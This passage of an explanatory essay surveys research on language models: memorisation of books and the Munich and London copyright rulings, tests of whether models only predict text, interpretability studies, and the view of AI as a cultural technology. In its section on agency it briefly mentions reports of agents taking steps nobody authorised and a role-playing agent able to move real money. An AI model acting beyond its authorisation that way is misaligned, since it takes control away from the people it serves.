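The researchers checked that good general prediction could not explain these results. In books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ends, the only passages that passed the test were copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it reproduced only quotations common on the web, such as Bible verses and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

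Repetition probably explains much of the difference between books. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their web text, and with enough data their models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones. Companies' training data contain passages from famous books many times over. Cooper and colleagues chose only half of their 200 books at random and picked the rest partly for their popularity or role in lawsuits, so their results do not show how common memorisation is across the whole collection.

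These findings contradict Chiang's claim that a search for an exact quotation would never succeed. A JPEG loses detail across the whole picture, whereas Llama 3.1 70B keeps a few books almost word for word and very little of the wording of most others. Fortnow's comparison has a similar problem, since the model has kept more of *1984* than the features the book shares with other possible novels.

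### Whether a model is a copy in law

Authors who sue AI companies tend to describe models as giant copying machines, and the companies reply that models contain only statistical correlations. The description matters because a court that finds a copy inside the weights can treat the model itself as infringing, even if a filter stops the chatbot from displaying the text. Cooper and colleagues point out that American courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs and could order the destruction of a model too.

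Two European courts reached opposite conclusions a week apart in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The court largely upheld GEMA's claims but dismissed one that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

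Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to the training itself.

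The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The High Court ruled on 4 November that the model was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had examples of lyrics that the chatbot had reproduced, while Getty did not argue that the weights stored its pictures. Getty argued that if making a model had involved copying, the model could be an infringing copy even if it contained no copy of the pictures. A court could therefore accept both the Munich view of memorisation and the London view of a model that stores no copies, and apply them to different works in the same model.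 By Cooper and colleagues' measurements, the Munich reasoning would fit Harry Potter in Llama 3.1 70B but would be difficult to extend to *Sandman Slim*. They conclude that such differences between books also make it harder for authors to sue as a single class.

The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing copy question. OpenAI appealed in Munich, and in September 2026 Hogan Lovells still listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court. According to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, the central issue is the status of memorisation.

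Complying with the Munich ruling may also be difficult. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, and suggests output filters, licences or retraining as possible responses. A filter could stop ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics, but by the court's reasoning the weights would still contain a copy.

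## Experiments on whether language models only predict text

A model could memorize almost none of its training text and still do nothing more than continue text plausibly. The best-known argument that language models do only this comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between language and something outside it, usually what the speaker wants to get across. Because text supplies only the language, they conclude that a model trained on text alone can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

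### The octopus and the parrot

Their main illustration has two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say this about similar messages, and A takes it as a real answer. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the only materials A has. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

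Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice. This counts against the prediction that such a system would fail, but it doesn't settle the argument, which covers only systems that learn from text alone. Developers now also use pictures and questions with marked answers, and Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from either.

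They also imagine a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then has to predict a program's output. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This concession seems to weaken the argument considerably, since ordinary text also contains many records of causes and effects, such as recipes, repair manuals and laboratory reports. The argument still holds for reference, because the octopus could learn everything the messages imply about coconuts and rope and still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile.

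The idea's popular name comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Bender discusses the paper and the octopus in an interview, Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender*. A parrot repeats sounds without knowing what they mean. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and refers to how a language model picks its words at random according to the probabilities it has computed.

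### What "only predicts" can mean

People who say that a language model only predicts the next word may be describing how developers trained it, what happens inside it, or what it could ever achieve. A claim about training can be checked against what developers did, while testing a claim about what happens inside a model requires experiments on the network. A claim about the limits of what models can achieve would be false if they produced valuable results that nobody had written down, so their recent mathematical discoveries are the most direct evidence on that question.

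The premise of the octopus argument is that the training data lack something, and the conclusion drawn directly from it is that no system could make up for the lack.

### Training on success

Base models are trained only to predict text, but developers also train current assistants with reinforcement learning. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering, probably reasons better because it was trained to maximise reward as well as to reduce prediction error. OpenAI has not published the full method.

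Suppose a model solves a certain kind of puzzle in one attempt out of a hundred. An automatic check rewards the successful attempt, and training makes the steps in it more probable. After many rounds, the model solves most such puzzles. Its probabilities, like those of the kettle model rewarded for answering "stove", no longer estimate what would come next in existing text. "Next-token prediction" still describes the form of the model's output, but not everything that developers trained it to do.

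The usual reply is that pretraining still shapes what the model does. The attempts that earn rewards come from a model that has already learned to imitate text, and training can't reward a solution that the model never produces.

### Decoding improbable messages

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that next-word prediction had shaped language models. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They reasoned as biologists do when they trace human back pain to a spine that evolved in animals that walked on four legs. If prediction had shaped the models, they should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to make no difference.

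One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding it only requires counting back the same number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

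GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is over 100 times more common in internet text than one that shifts them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place version, but turned the 12-place version into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer with 7/5 and 31.

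These results came from models that developers had not trained specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. How common a task was mattered much less than before. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%, although it used far more tokens on the rarer task. A difference in accuracy reappeared on a harder sorting task, in which every word began with *i* and o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

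Training for reasoning therefore reduced the effect of probability without removing it, at least in this model. The retest used a model from September 2024 and only a few tasks, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems. An agent that can run code could decode the cipher with a short program, and McCoy and colleagues suggest adding this kind of ability as a possible remedy.

The same figures are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a model only produces plausible sentences. A program that did only this would almost never decode an improbable message correctly by luck, so a model that decodes 47% of such messages must be using the cipher. Probability can still influence the model alongside other processes, just as people find smudged handwriting easier to read when the sentence is predictable.

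### Othello boards

Researchers often study what happens inside a model by training one on a small world whose rules they know completely. The best-known example is a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on Othello, a board game in which two players place pieces on 64 squares. They trained a model on lists of moves, with each move recorded only as the square where a player had placed a piece. They then used simple programs called probes to try to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes largely succeeded, although the model had never received a picture or description of a board. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that position.

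This was early evidence that predicting a sequence can produce a world model, an internal representation of what the sequence describes. Researchers still dispute how good that representation is. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that probes can't show which of several possible representations a network relies on. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, and each network's preferred next move was legal more than 99% of the time. They then trained a network further to output the whole board. It often output a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so it had recovered enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

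However, the same study found that pretraining on moves helped with other questions about the board. After further training, one pretrained network was 95.6% accurate at telling whether black or white had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for a network of the same design without the pretraining. So the pretrained network had probably learned an incomplete representation of the board, not just which moves tend to follow which.

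### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' more famous experiment tested whether a network that had learned to predict planets' orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravity. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses can't handle.

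1. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in the training data.
2. They gave the network a small number of examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the force elsewhere. A network that already represented Newton's law should need few examples.
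3. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the network's answers.

The network predicted the forces badly, and the search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas left out distance. A simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities led the search to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

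Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models first had to recognise the problem. Most of the results were poor. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so the failure was in applying it.

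Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data had been presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were neighbours. It never learned their arrangement accurately, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

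Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how well simple probes could recover Newton's force and the measurements of Kepler's ellipse from the network. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Newton's force | Kepler's ellipse |
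|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. It couldn't do this with only two positions, and it represented the force instead. But the networks with a longer history predicted more accurately. This seems to be the most important result of the exchange, because it means training for better prediction can lead away from the deeper explanation. The original failure was also less general than it looked, since a modest change in the set-up was enough to produce a representation of force. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and a simplified version of the task, so they did not show that their network would apply Newton's law to a new problem.

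### Words that a model has not written

Small networks trained on games or orbits may differ from commercial models, which learn from far more varied data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the processing of a Claude model as it wrote rhyming verse. They found that the model represented a possible rhyme for the end of a line before it began writing that line, and that it ended the line differently when they suppressed that word. The model still produced one token at a time, but its choice of some tokens took into account what would come later.

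Anthropic published a broader study in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues. Its main idea comes from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and that a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared "workspace". Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in Claude, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

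A model like Claude processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. The last layer's numbers determine the probabilities for the next token. The researchers took the numbers at a middle layer, *h*, and estimated how a small change in them would affect the last layer's numbers at that point in the text and later. They averaged this effect over a thousand sample texts to get *J*. They then read *J* × *h* as if it were the last layer's numbers, which gives a ranked list of words that *h* tends to make the model write at some point. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for *J*.

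In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the internal representation of soccer with that of rugby and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, the substituted item became one of the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials.

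Gurnee and colleagues tested whether any internal representation of rugby would have had this effect. They split the model's full representation of each concept into the part that the lens could express and the remainder, and adjusted both to the same strength. The part that the lens could express accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the full representation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

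Another test is more relevant to the claim that models only predict the next word. The researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the later middle layers and then "seven". In the last few layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word. Neither nine nor seven appeared in the instructions or the sentence, so the calculation was separate from the prediction of the next token.

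One could reply that a model that does arithmetic is still a predictor, because good prediction may require arithmetic. This is right about the training objective and consistent with the study. The results also give it some support, because the lens finds Claude's intermediate steps in the form of words that Claude might later output. But anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that the model contains only word statistics.

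The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also derives its lists from effects on output, so Gurnee and colleagues expected some connection with what the model says. In a stronger test, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and removing the internal representations of those principles mostly reversed the improvement. This is hard to explain if the representations play no part in how the model chooses its actions.

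Anthropic carried out this research on its own models, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, a useful but limited check. Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the study changed while they were writing, partly in response to their questions.

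Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the brain's full workspace. Claude has no clearly separate input processors, for example, and the broadcasting they found happens in a single pass through the layers, while in the brain it depends on signals that loop back. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. Hugging Face's article likewise says the result does not show whether Claude has them.

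### A predictor that plays characters

In another version of the prediction description, a model's output can look purposeful. The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed in 2022 that a language model is a simulator, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar view, called role play, in 2023. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) lists it among the mental models people use to make sense of AI. Text on the web comes from millions of people with different knowledge and aims, so a model has to write as a furious tenant would to continue a furious letter to a landlord, and as a physicist would to continue a physics lecture. On this view, the anger belongs to the character, not to the program that predicts the text.

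This view explains why the same model can argue both sides of a question, and why a chatbot's statement that it is afraid is weak evidence of fear. It fits base models best, because they have no character of their own and take one from whatever text they receive. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default.

Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this change inside Claude when they compared a post-trained model with its base model. In the post-trained model, reactions that suit the assistant, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. When the model played another character, the lens showed words such as "fictional". This suggests that the assistant is more than one role among many, since traces of it remain while the model plays another. A defender of the simulator view could answer that an actor who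 has played one part for years also brings some of it to the next.

A model that plays a thief can transfer real money if it has access to a bank account. AI agents can therefore act on dangerous goals even if only the characters they play have goals, though some people take this view to mean that they can't.

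## The argument that AI is a cultural and social technology

If the characters that a language model plays come from human writing, talking to a chatbot is also an indirect encounter with the writers. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how young children learn, has made this the centre of her account of AI. Her early writing on AI compared it with young children. In *Possible Minds*, Gopnik (2019) described AI as largely a set of techniques for finding statistical patterns in data. She gave a more specific account in a *Wall Street Journal* essay in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, classing models such as GPT-3 with writing, print and libraries. In the essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, she wrote that these models are neither intelligent agents nor "deceptively dumb", because intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for them.

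### Transmission and truth

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, gave the proposal a basis in psychology. They distinguish two ways of learning. In transmission, people adopt what others believe or do, whether or not it is right. In truth-seeking, they infer what the world is like from what they see and hear, and revise their beliefs when new evidence contradicts them. A child who wonders why a toy lights up can ask an adult, which is transmission, or try different blocks on it until a pattern appears, which is truth-seeking.

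Copying and discovery can conflict. Children who watch an adult perform a long series of actions often copy every step, including those that contribute nothing to the result. This preserves complicated skills that nobody fully understands, but a child who learns this way doesn't find out which steps matter. A culture needs both, since copying would be pointless if nobody discovered anything.

According to Yiu and colleagues, language models are very good at transmission, but nothing in their training is designed to make them seek truth. They therefore dislike the word "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally tells true statements from false ones. They also point out that a model's probabilities don't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. A model might give "heads" a probability of 50% because the coin is fair, and give the same figure to one of two dates for a battle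 because its training text contained little about the battle. More text would help with the date but not with the coin. Farrell, the political scientist who later worked with Gopnik, introduces her idea with a scene from a Philip K. Dick novel in which a soft drink stand vanishes and leaves behind a sheet of paper with the words "soft drink stand" on it.

On this view, models can still do more than copy. A Wikipedia article contains text that none of its editors could have produced alone, and Yiu and colleagues think language models generalise in a similar way. They don't extend this to discoveries that go well beyond existing knowledge, and they support this limit with tests in which children beat the models of 2023 at finding new uses for familiar objects. But it is hard to say exactly where the limit is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites work that extracted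 latent knowledge about materials science from a very simple program that represents each word by the words that tend to occur near it. Such knowledge is implicit in the published text, though no author may ever have stated it.

### From culture to institutions

In their 2025 article in *Science*, Gopnik, Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans extended the account from culture to social institutions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

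1. People depend on what earlier people learned, and technologies such as writing and print change how they pass it on.
2. Large societies also depend on markets, bureaucracies and elections, which coordinate people by reducing complicated facts to simple summaries.
3. Large models summarise an enormous amount of human writing and let people rework it.
4. Large models therefore belong with these technologies and institutions, and it is a mistake to treat them as intelligent agents.

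The first three steps support the comparison, but a large model could still resemble a market in one respect and an agent in another. To rule that out, Farrell and colleagues also need the premise that these models cannot perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals.

The second step draws on three twentieth-century thinkers. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices summarise facts that no one person could gather. In his best-known example, a source of tin disappears somewhere in the world. The price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, although few of them know why.

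The anthropologist James Scott was more worried about what such summaries leave out. He argued that states govern by sorting people and things into categories that officials can handle. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, for example, officials recorded little about a forest except its timber yield, and foresters planted single species in straight rows to increase that yield. The first generation of trees did well, but later ones grew poorly, because the old forests had depended on undergrowth, insects and fungi that officials didn't record.

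Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and AI, supplied a general theory. He argued that individuals can take in and process very little information, so they rely on institutions such as firms and markets to process much of it for them. He classed these institutions with computers as artificial systems that process information. He had also seen a group of people do a computer's work. Shalizi (2025) recounts in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that Simon and Allen Newell had written one of the first AI programs by January 1956, but their computer had not arrived. They copied the parts of the program onto index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who followed the instructions and proved theorems in logic.

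In their May 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi treat prices, official categories and language models as coarse-grainings. They ask what a coarse-graining leaves out and who gains from the omission. One of their examples is grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago, which let buyers trade without inspecting every load.

Suppose the top grade allowed up to 2% dirt. A farmer whose grain had 3% would get the second-grade price. The owner of the grain elevator could mix it with an equal amount of grain that had 1%, and sell it all as top grade. Because the grades didn't distinguish 1% from 2%, the elevator owner could collect the value of the difference. Farmers felt that someone was stealing from them but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people who lose out to AI systems to have the same difficulty.

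Language models clearly summarise, but it is less clear that they coordinate people. William Cullerne Bown has objected that markets yield a single number and elections a winner, so language models are a cultural technology and not a social one. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell replies that bureaucracies produce classifications, which people also use for many purposes. This answers Bown, but markets also differ from language models in another way. The price of tin coordinates manufacturers because they all face much the same price and because it moves when they respond to it. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question in different words may get different advice, and following that advice doesn't change the model's weights.

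Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge both problems, and their most convincing example of coordination is modest. The branches of the American armed forces use so many different terms that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise them, and a language model could translate between the branches. But some of the terms differ for good practical reasons, which a smooth translation would hide.

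### Who is behind a cover letter

Suppose someone applying for a job at a museum asks a chatbot for a cover letter. The model has trained on many earlier letters and gives high probabilities to what they share, such as an opening that names the post and a paragraph that connects past work to it. Shalizi counts the thousands of earlier applicants among the people behind the new letter. He also includes people who wrote job-hunting handbooks and workers who rated the chatbot's answers, though their connection to it is weaker. Someone who asks for help with a line of code similarly draws on programmers who answered questions on the website Stack Overflow.

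Researchers with access to a model and its training text can partly measure the relationship using influence functions, which estimate mathematically how an output would change if a particular document had been given more or less weight in training. In principle, they could list the letters that contributed most to the applicant's second paragraph.

Shalizi uses a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun to explain why such borrowing is valuable. Intelligence belongs to one person and dies with them, while intellect is what intelligent people leave for others. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet, for example, can use it. Much of intellect consists of conventions, such as the fixed layout of a scientific paper, which lets a reader find the methods without reading everything else. Large models have learned nearly all such conventions, so in Shalizi's view they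 give people access to stored intellect, not to creative intelligence.

The earlier applicants who supplied the text for the cover letter almost certainly received nothing for it. Farrell and colleagues see this as part of an old conflict between those who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but each side earns more if the other is paid less. AI may make the conflict worse, because a few companies own the models and can process nearly all the available text at once.

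If 500 applicants use the same model, the museum may also receive 500 rather similar letters, because a model is most accurate about situations that are common in its training text. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make society uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to unfamiliar ways of living. Farrell and colleagues don't predict which effect will be stronger with AI. They suggest that developers could counter uniformity by having models with different perspectives debate each other.

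Societies used editors, peer review and libel law to limit the harms of print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators to limit the harms of markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these institutions worked unevenly and arose only through long, organised effort.

In *A more interesting upside of AI*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood finds the idea of AI as a "cultural technology" exciting, though he thinks the phrase has disappointed people because they hear it as a demotion from superintelligence. Writing let people step back from speech, compare texts and eventually invent new forms such as the scientific paper, and he hopes that models will let people survey and edit styles and habits of thought in the same way. An early and crude example was a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic amplified one part of its internal activity.

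### Four versions of the idea

In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell (2025) distinguishes four versions of the view. One example that helps show how they differ is a lawyer citing a court case that a chatbot invented.

In the version Farrell calls Gopnikism, culture is mainly a store of useful knowledge about the world, so the invented case is an error in transmission. Interactionists, who follow the anthropologist Dan Sperber, would ask why the lawyer believed it. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is trying to mislead them, but a chatbot has no such intention, and its wrong guesses tend to be plausible. Two scholars Farrell quotes therefore expect a growing gap between what seems true to people and what is true.

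Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby hold that the most important properties of language don't depend on the world it describes or on what speakers intend. They would see the invented case as competent legal language and ask what happens to courts and offices when machines can produce such language cheaply. The fourth version is Murray Shanahan's idea of role play, in which the model continues playing the part of a knowledgeable lawyer.

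These versions lead to different expectations about agents. Gopnik treats AI's lack of contact with the world as a serious limit, while Weatherby doesn't consider it a defect. Shanahan thinks people might one day reasonably treat such systems as conscious. So someone can call AI a cultural technology without believing it will always be a tool.

### AI inside a bureaucracy

Most of Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 essay is about bureaucracy. They think speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at every kind of thinking, has already done harm there. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs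 then anyway.

Farrell and Shalizi connect this to a picture of bureaucracy as a chain of command that distorts orders on their way down. Obedient machines would solve the problem if distortion were all there was to it, but Simon's studies showed officials weighing competing aims. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s and 1940s, had to stimulate the economy and also give immediate help to the unemployed, and these aims could call for different projects. Someone has to make a political decision about what each aim is worth before any calculation can settle how much of one to give up for the other.

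They also expect statistical models to handle unusual cases badly. A clerk who meets a case the rules don't cover may come to understand the rules better, while a model may apply the nearest familiar pattern with high confidence. In a public consultation, a model can sort thousands of comments by theme and still miss the one that reports a new problem. Officials will also try to influence the model's input, just as Chinese provincial officials have manipulated the statistics their superiors use to judge them.

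The point about conflicting aims seems right, and it would still hold with better models. The point about unusual cases is weaker, because it depends on how current models perform, and Farrell and Shalizi offer little direct evidence on that. They say they are not trying to test their view against its rivals or to predict the future, so their essay is more useful as a guide to what researchers should study than as a forecast.

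### Reinforcement learning, tools and agency

Farrell and colleagues may well be right that scaling (adding data and computing power to current designs) will not turn large models into agents. But this matters less now, because developers have also changed how they train models and what they connect them to.

Yiu and colleagues had allowed for such changes. They wrote in 2023 that reinforcement learning systems, especially those that build a model of their surroundings, do something similar to truth-seeking, unlike typical language models. Developers now reward language models for proofs and programs that pass an automatic check. A proof checker accepts a proof only if its steps are valid, whether or not people like it or it resembles earlier text. So the claim that nothing in the training aims at truth is no longer accurate, at least in mathematics and programming. It still fits better in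 subjects such as history, where few answers can easily be checked automatically.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related objection when he interviewed Gopnik for *Conversations with Tyler* in October 2025 (*Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*). He said that the *Science* article didn't consider reasoning models, which can prove theorems and solve economics problems he has just made up. Gopnik answered that the web also contains patterns of reasoning, and that these models find and reproduce them, much as a child applies a formula for multiplication. She compared the models to her university's library, which contains more information than any one person knows. She said she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. Cowen replied that they already do this in biology.

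Gopnik's answer explains where a model's first attempts at a problem come from, but not what happens when a checker rewards the rare successful attempts and training makes them common. Her demand for experiments is still a fair test, and a system could pass it.

Shalizi goes further and denies that language models have goals even in the way a thermostat does. He writes that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. But a thermostat has a goal only in the sense that it compares the temperature with a setting and acts to reduce the difference. A coding agent that keeps editing a program until it passes its tests meets this standard. Shalizi could correctly reply that the whole system meets it, not the model alone, but companies now sell the whole system, and it acts on the world. His further claim that these models don't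 plan is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Claude represents a possible rhyme before it begins the line.

Current agents do less well by the stricter standard in the *Science* article. A coding agent can revise its view of a program during a task, but its weights usually stay the same, so it starts the next task without what it learned unless it saved a note. People also set most of its goals, though this is less reassuring given reports of agents taking steps nobody had authorised.

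AI systems can still be compared with institutions even if some of them are agents. Farrell and colleagues mention that companies can have a kind of legal personhood. A company can sue, borrow money and buy a competitor, and social scientists still study it as a way of coordinating people. An AI agent could likewise take actions with serious consequences while drawing nearly all its knowledge from human writing. But the view would then not justify the reassurance that some readers take from it. Shalizi says that worrying about uncontrollable AI makes as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. His analogy fits chatbots better than it fits agents, which can send emails and delete files.

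### Machines as a source of culture

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues proposed a rival view in their 2023 article *Machine Culture*. They also look for AI's effects in culture, but they give machines a larger role in it. Culture evolves as people produce new variations, pass them on and select among them, and Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines are changing all three processes. Recommendation algorithms affect whom and what people learn from, chatbots pass on knowledge, and other programs generate new game strategies, art and scientific results.

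In the board game Go, people imitate discoveries made by machines. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind described in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without records of human games, and professional players now study and copy the moves such programs play. A defender of Gopnik could point out that AlphaGo Zero was not trained on human text, and that Yiu and colleagues allowed that reinforcement learning systems can find new things. That defence is weaker now that developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models.

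A discovery adds to culture only if others can build on it. Psychologists call this building the ratchet effect, because each generation starts where the last one stopped. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* raises the question of whether a language model could "lock in" an innovation by recognising and explaining how it improves on earlier solutions. AlphaGo Zero couldn't explain its moves, so people had to work out why they were good. A language model can at least write an explanation, although it may be wrong.

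The two views are similar. Farrell and colleagues cite Brinkmann's article with apparent approval, and both groups expect AI to change how knowledge spreads. They differ over how much of that knowledge will originate with machines.

### A Singularity in the past

Farrell and colleagues contrast cultural and social technologies with steam and electricity, but not because cultural and social technologies always have larger effects. Steam and electricity can change a culture without being cultural technologies, while a cultural technology such as Wikipedia may have only limited effects. A reader commenting on their announcement asked why steam engines shouldn't count as social technologies too, and suggested that all technologies lie on a continuum.

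Shalizi partly distinguishes cultural technologies from others by requiring that they change how people pass on what they know. A steam engine does not meet this requirement, because it pumps water whether or not anyone learns from it. The boundary is still not sharp, since steam railways also carried newspapers and letters.

In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell writes that the dispute between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology essay is about "speed and shoggoths". In H. P. Lovecraft's stories, shoggoths are monstrous servants that rebelled against their masters, and AI engineers use the name for whatever may lie behind a chatbot's polite manner. The *AI 2027* scenario includes both rapid change and rebellious machines, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither. Farrell says his own view is easier to reach from theirs, but he later added a note clarifying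 that it is not halfway between the two.

Farrell starts from Shalizi's 2010 essay, which claims that the Singularity has already happened and was the Industrial Revolution. The Industrial Revolution brought unpredictable technical change and huge impersonal systems, such as markets and bureaucracies, that are indifferent to the people inside them. For Farrell, these systems were the first shoggoths, and language models are the latest. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that society takes up new technologies slowly, but he attributes more of the delay to politics. Using a new technology well can require reorganising much of society, and people fight over which changes to make and who should benefit.

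## Experiments on imitation, discovery and sameness

The cultural-technology view leads to the testable predictions that language models pass on what people know without discovering anything, and that they make culture more uniform. Gopnik's group tested the first by giving models and young children the same puzzles.

### Teapots and blickets

Yiu and colleagues asked 42 children aged three to seven, and 30 adults, to solve problems without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a stove or a round-bottomed teapot. Rulers and compasses often appear together, but only the teapot has a useful shape. Children chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. Five language models answered a written version. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, at about 76%, and the other four scored below 60%. When asked instead which object goes best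 with a compass, GPT-4 did nearly as well as people.

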